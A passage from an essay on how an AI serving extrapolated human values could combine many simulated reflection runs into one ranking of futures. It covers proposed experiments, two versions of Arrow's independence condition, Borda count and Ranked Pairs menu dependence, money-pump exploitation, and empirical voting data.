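None of these studies measured how close the endpoint rankings of extrapolation runs come to being single-peaked. Researchers could begin by interviewing a volunteer at length about their values, then having a language model simulate the volunteer's reflection 1,000 times, varying the order of the arguments each time. Each run would end with a ranking of the same five futures, which should differ in several respects. They would also need to repeat some runs exactly and ask for the ranking in different formats, to find out how much of the variation comes from the model's inconsistency.

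The researchers could then calculate S. They should find the best line using half of the runs and test it on the other half, because searching for one can make random rankings look more orderly than they are. Random rankings of five futures would fit a given line about 13 per cent of the time, so a much higher share would show that the runs had a common structure.

A low S would not by itself show that majority rule fails, so the researchers should also count cycles. With 1,000 runs, a majority of 54 per cent or more would be unlikely if the possible runs were evenly divided, so a cycle in which all three majorities were that large would probably reflect a real pattern in the endpoints. Cycles would matter most among the leading futures, since a cycle among the worst ones would not affect which future the AI chose.

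Varying the length of reflection would test whether S rises as the simulated person learns more, as it did among the better-informed participants in the Deliberative Polls. If S fell instead, better extrapolation would make the runs harder to combine. Comparing isolated runs with runs that exchange conclusions would show whether discussion helps.

The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with different language models. A model trained on political debate might place every issue on a left-right scale, which would give the runs a common line that did not come from the volunteer. As another check, researchers could randomly assign people to groups, give each group the same arguments in a different order over several weeks, and compare the groups' final rankings. This would show how much order affects people in general, but not how many endpoints any one person could reach, because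 nobody can return to their original state of mind and reflect again.

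## What an AI loses if its ranking depends on other options

If such experiments showed that runs often produce majority cycles, an AI that has only rankings would probably need a rule that violates independence, such as the Borda count. People can easily misjudge what the AI would lose by using such a rule, because writers use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for two different conditions.

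### Two conditions with one name

Arrow's condition compares two profiles over the same list of futures, which may differ in where the runs place C. The other condition requires that adding C to the list, or removing C from it, leave the combined order of A and B unchanged when the runs' rankings stay the same. A rule that violates this second condition is menu-dependent.

The 2011 post by lukeprog states the second condition, because it is about introducing a new option. Arrow may have made the same mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he motivated his condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the votes are in, arguing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. But in this example the list of candidates changes while everyone's preferences stay the same. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had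 confused his condition with another one, and Bordes and Tideman defended a contrary view in 1991.

A rule can violate either condition without violating the other. Suppose an AI copies run 1's ranking when the list has three futures and run 2's when it has two. On any given list, the ranking comes from a single run, so Arrow's condition holds, but removing C can reverse the order of A and B. Now suppose the AI applies the Borda count to A, B and C, learns that C is impossible, and crosses it off the combined ranking without recounting. Removing C cannot change the order of A and B, so this method is not menu-dependent, but it violates Arrow's condition because the runs' rankings of C helped determine that order.

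*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) treats the two conditions as equivalent, but only half of its proof works for Arrow's version. Suppose an AI recounts for every list, using only the rankings of the futures on it, and removing a future never changes the order of the others. If each run orders A and B the same way in two profiles, removing every other future makes those profiles identical, so the AI orders A and B the same way in both. The removals didn't change that order, so it must also be the same in the original profiles, as Arrow's condition requires. The other half of the proof uses independence to compare a long list with a short one, which Arrow's condition does not cover. The AI that switches between runs 1 and 2 is a counterexample to that half.

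The valid half and Arrow's theorem together imply that an AI that recounts for every list must sometimes be menu-dependent, unless it gives up another of Arrow's requirements. To avoid menu dependence, it has to keep using the rankings of futures no longer on the list.

### When the list grows

In the earlier five-run example, three runs rank the futures A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The table shows how the Borda count changes as the list grows to include more versions of C, if every run ranks those versions as tied.

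| Futures on the list | Points for A | Points for B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 2 | A |
| A, B and C | 6 | 7 | B |
| A, B and two versions of C | 9 | 12 | B |
| A, B and ten versions of C | 33 | 52 | B |

Every run ranks C below B, so there is no reason to choose C while B is available. Yet adding C to the options moves B ahead of A. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, criticizes the Borda count for being "highly and implausibly sensitive" to options that everyone ranks below some other option, and to minor variants of options already listed.

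An election has a fixed list of candidates, but an AI may keep thinking of new futures and finding that old ones are impossible. Suppose it knows only of futures A and B and spends years working towards A. It then thinks of C, recounts and switches to B. Later it learns that C is physically impossible, recounts again and goes back to A.

The first switch may be reasonable. If Maskin is right that positions reveal strength of preference, the two runs that place C between B and A probably prefer B to A strongly, so thinking of C gave the AI new evidence about A and B. The second switch is harder to defend, because C being impossible is no evidence about how strongly those runs prefer B. The AI should still use what it learned and stay with B. So Maskin's reason for violating Arrow's independence is also a reason to avoid this kind of menu dependence. It doesn't justify counting duplicates either,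 since a tenth version of C adds points without adding evidence.

### Can anyone exploit the AI?

A common objection to shifting preferences is that a trader could exploit them with a money pump, a series of swaps that the agent accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own standards. The 2013 post favors weakening independence over giving up transitivity because of a similar worry. But if the AI recalculates the Borda count for each set of options, the problem returns, because with two options the Borda count is the same as majority rule, which can produce cycles.

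In the circle of three runs, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the AI is on course for A, and a trader offers C instead for a small fee. The AI accepts because two of the three runs rank C above A. It then pays a second fee to exchange C for B and a third to exchange B for A, because two of the three runs favor each trade. The AI ends up with A again but has paid three fees, and every run ranks this outcome below keeping A from the start.

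MacAskill and colleagues doubt that this objection to their version of the Borda count is sound. They cite Arif Ahmed's argument that agents whose preferences are cyclic across different choices can avoid being exploited. Whether an AI can avoid exploitation depends on how it plans.

Suppose the AI knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the trader will leave as soon as the AI refuses one. It can then work backwards from the last offer, where it would exchange B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean exchanging C for A, and the AI would refuse because two of the three runs rank C higher. That means accepting the first offer leaves it with C, which it prefers to A for the same reason. The AI accepts the first offer, pays one fee and stops, and the result is not worse in every run.

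Looking ahead does not help the AI against a more persistent trader. Suppose the trader makes three offers whatever the AI replies, each time offering the future that the majority ranks above the AI's current one. The AI knows that it will accept the last offer. It will therefore end one step further round the circle if it refuses the second offer, and two steps further if it accepts. The majority prefers the future two steps on to the future one step on, so the AI accepts. The same reasoning leads it to accept the first offer, and it ends with A again, having paid all three fees.

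As with partial rankings, the AI could protect itself by remembering what it has given up and refusing the last swap. It could also choose once among all the final outcomes and keep to that choice. The Borda count would never select A minus three fees from that list, since it respects unanimity. The money pump therefore works only on an AI that recounts at every offer, ignores its history and cannot commit to a plan.

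An AI can be exploited even when its ranking contains no circle. In the five-run example, someone who controls a resource needed for C could repeatedly make C possible and then impossible. An AI that recounted each time would move from A to B and back, using up resources with every switch. It can prevent this by continuing to count C after C becomes impossible.

Memory and planning don't protect the AI from someone who suggests C just to make B win. The AI suffers no certain loss here, since two runs do prefer B. But for an AI meant to serve extrapolated values, this manipulation is a more serious problem than the trader's fees.

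### Options that matter without being chosen

Some effects of unchosen options are legitimate. In a comment on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky suggested that the parties in his equal-money auction might have to pay both to bring about outcomes and to prevent them. Removing an outcome that would not have happened can then change what people pay, and he thought that morally it should.

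Suppose three runs have 10 units each, and C will happen unless they spend a total of 12 units to prevent it. Runs 1 and 2 strongly oppose C and spend 6 each on this, which leaves them a total of 8 units to spend on A. Run 3 does not object to C and spends all 10 of its units on B, so B wins. If C had been impossible, runs 1 and 2 would have had 20 units to spend on A, and A would have won, even though C does not happen in either case.

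Runs 1 and 2 received protection from C in exchange for their money, which one could call fair. But the auction also rewards threats, since anyone who can add a future to the list can drain the budgets of runs with strong preferences against it. Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't justify C's influence in the Borda count, because that influence has nothing to do with the cost of preventing C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example, from Marc Fleurbaey. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. This division is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's fruit. To check, we need to know how each ranks the division in which they swap baskets, even if nobody proposes the swap. Anyone who prefers envy-free divisions must use these rankings when comparing this division with others, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

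This kind of fairness matters when the runs start from different people. It requires information about the swapped division, but that division need not be available. So, like Maskin's argument, it supports violating Arrow's condition but does not support menu dependence.

### Fixing the list or weighting it

The AI could avoid menu dependence by ranking all possible futures once and for all. MacAskill and colleagues doubted that anyone could work out the scores, but an AI could estimate them by comparing A with 1,000 randomly chosen futures for each run. The share ranked below A would usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true share, and the AI could use such estimates in place of exact Borda points.

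But choosing futures at random requires a probability for each kind of future, which is the same as the measure that MacAskill and colleagues give to options. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea with one's left hand tomorrow at 3pm. This settles how to divide an option into parts, since the parts must add up to the whole, but not how large two unrelated options are.

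In the five-run example, suppose A, B and C have weights that sum to 1, and each run scores a future by the weight ranked below it minus the weight ranked above it. B then beats A only if C has more than one-fifth of the weight, so someone has to decide whether it does.

Physics provides no obvious weighting. If every possible arrangement of matter had equal weight, lifeless worlds would get nearly all the weight, because hardly any arrangements contain life. The order of two futures would then depend almost entirely on the runs that rank lifeless worlds between them. One run that ranked B below a lifeless universe could outweigh thousands that ranked B slightly above A.

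Nehring proposes weights that depend on the rankings. A simple version would give no weight to any future that every run ranks below some other future. In the five-run example, C would get no weight, so A would come first whether or not C was on the list. But the AI would lose any evidence that C provided about strength of preference.

An AI could also use a rule that duplicates cannot affect. Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. The Ranked Pairs rule accepts majority preferences from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Removing a clone does not change the winner, except that one clone may replace the other. If the majorities contain no ties or cycles, Ranked Pairs returns the majority ranking, and removing a future leaves the others in the same order. The rule is therefore menu-dependent only in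 the less common profiles where ties or cycles occur.

Delemazure (2026) shows in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that, with at least four options, Ranked Pairs and two other clone-proof rules lose their guarantee if some voters do not rank the two options next to each other, however few those voters are. The results were better in actual votes from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating judges. The closer two options were to being clones, the less likely it was that removing one would change the outcome, especially under the clone-proof rules. Two futures that differ by one tree should be very close to clones.

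Ranked Pairs has a different weakness. Adding runs can make the result worse by those runs' own rankings, a fault Moulin found in methods of this kind. Programmers choosing between Ranked Pairs and the Borda count must therefore accept problems from either extra runs or extra options. They can fix the number of runs in advance, but they cannot know how many futures the AI will think of, which is a reason to prefer Ranked Pairs.

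### How often other options change the order

In *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems*, Pandit and Cutrone (2023) simulated 13 voting rules to estimate how often each violates Arrow's independence condition. The figures below are for 10,000 voters, with every possible tally of rankings equally likely.

| Rule | Violations with three options | Violations with four options |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs | 75.9% | 98.7% |
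| Borda count | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| Plurality | 100% | 100% |

Pairwise majority, which satisfies independence, failed to produce a transitive ranking in 6.3 per cent of the simulations with three options and 24.1 per cent of those with four.

These high rates include every profile in which rearranging the other options *could* change the order of some pair. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank A above B, and the only other option is C. Under the Borda count, if those 60 never place C between A and B, they put A ahead by 60 points. If the other 40 all place C between B and A, they put B ahead by 80 points, so B finishes above A. With three options, such a reversal is possible whenever the majority for some pair is smaller than two-thirds. The simulation therefore shows how often majorities are narrow enough for a third option to matter. Random profiles have many narrow majorities, and Sana and colleagues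 point out that researchers widely regard these distributions as unrealistic.

Sana and colleagues measure menu dependence by removing each candidate in turn, recounting, and checking how many pairs of the remaining candidates have changed places. The score ranges from 0, if every removal reverses the whole ranking, to 1, if no pair ever changes places. The five-run example scores 0.67, because one of the three possible removals reverses the remaining pair.

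In a five-candidate election in Renfrewshire, Scotland, in 2022, the Borda count scored 0.93, with 2 reversals in 30 comparisons. Plurality scored 0.80, with 6 reversals. The single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates and passes on their votes, scored 0.73, with 8 reversals. Across 1,070 Scottish elections, the Borda count scored highest more often than any of the other four rules tested, which did not include Ranked Pairs.

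American data suggest that the Borda count rarely passes over an option that most voters rank first, though it does so in the five-run example. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) applied five versions of the Borda count to 421 elections, of which 228 had a candidate whom most voters ranked first. Two versions failed to elect this candidate in 3 elections, and a third failed in one.

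These results are encouraging for an AI that compares a short list of clearly different futures. They provide little evidence about a list full of near-duplicates, because no election has a ballot like that.

The number of reversals in a ranking doesn't show how much they matter, since two futures may change places when they are almost equally good. Researchers measure the possible loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best option's average value to the winner's. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds much better distortion guarantees for the Borda count and the Copeland rule than for plurality, although all three violate independence. Neither Borda nor Copeland is always better than the other.

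Some of this loss occurs whether or not the ranking depends on other options. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that when there are many responses and each annotator compares only one pair, no voting rule can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). Here each response is worth between 0 and 1 to an annotator, and β measures how reliably annotators choose the response they prefer. If β is 10, annotators almost always choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0, and the limit is about 5.

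In the worst case, a few annotators value one response very highly, while the rest slightly prefer any alternative. The two groups' choices cancel out, so each comparison is as uninformative as a coin toss, and no rule can identify the valuable response. An AI that learned its ranking from single comparisons would face the same limit even if its rule satisfied independence.
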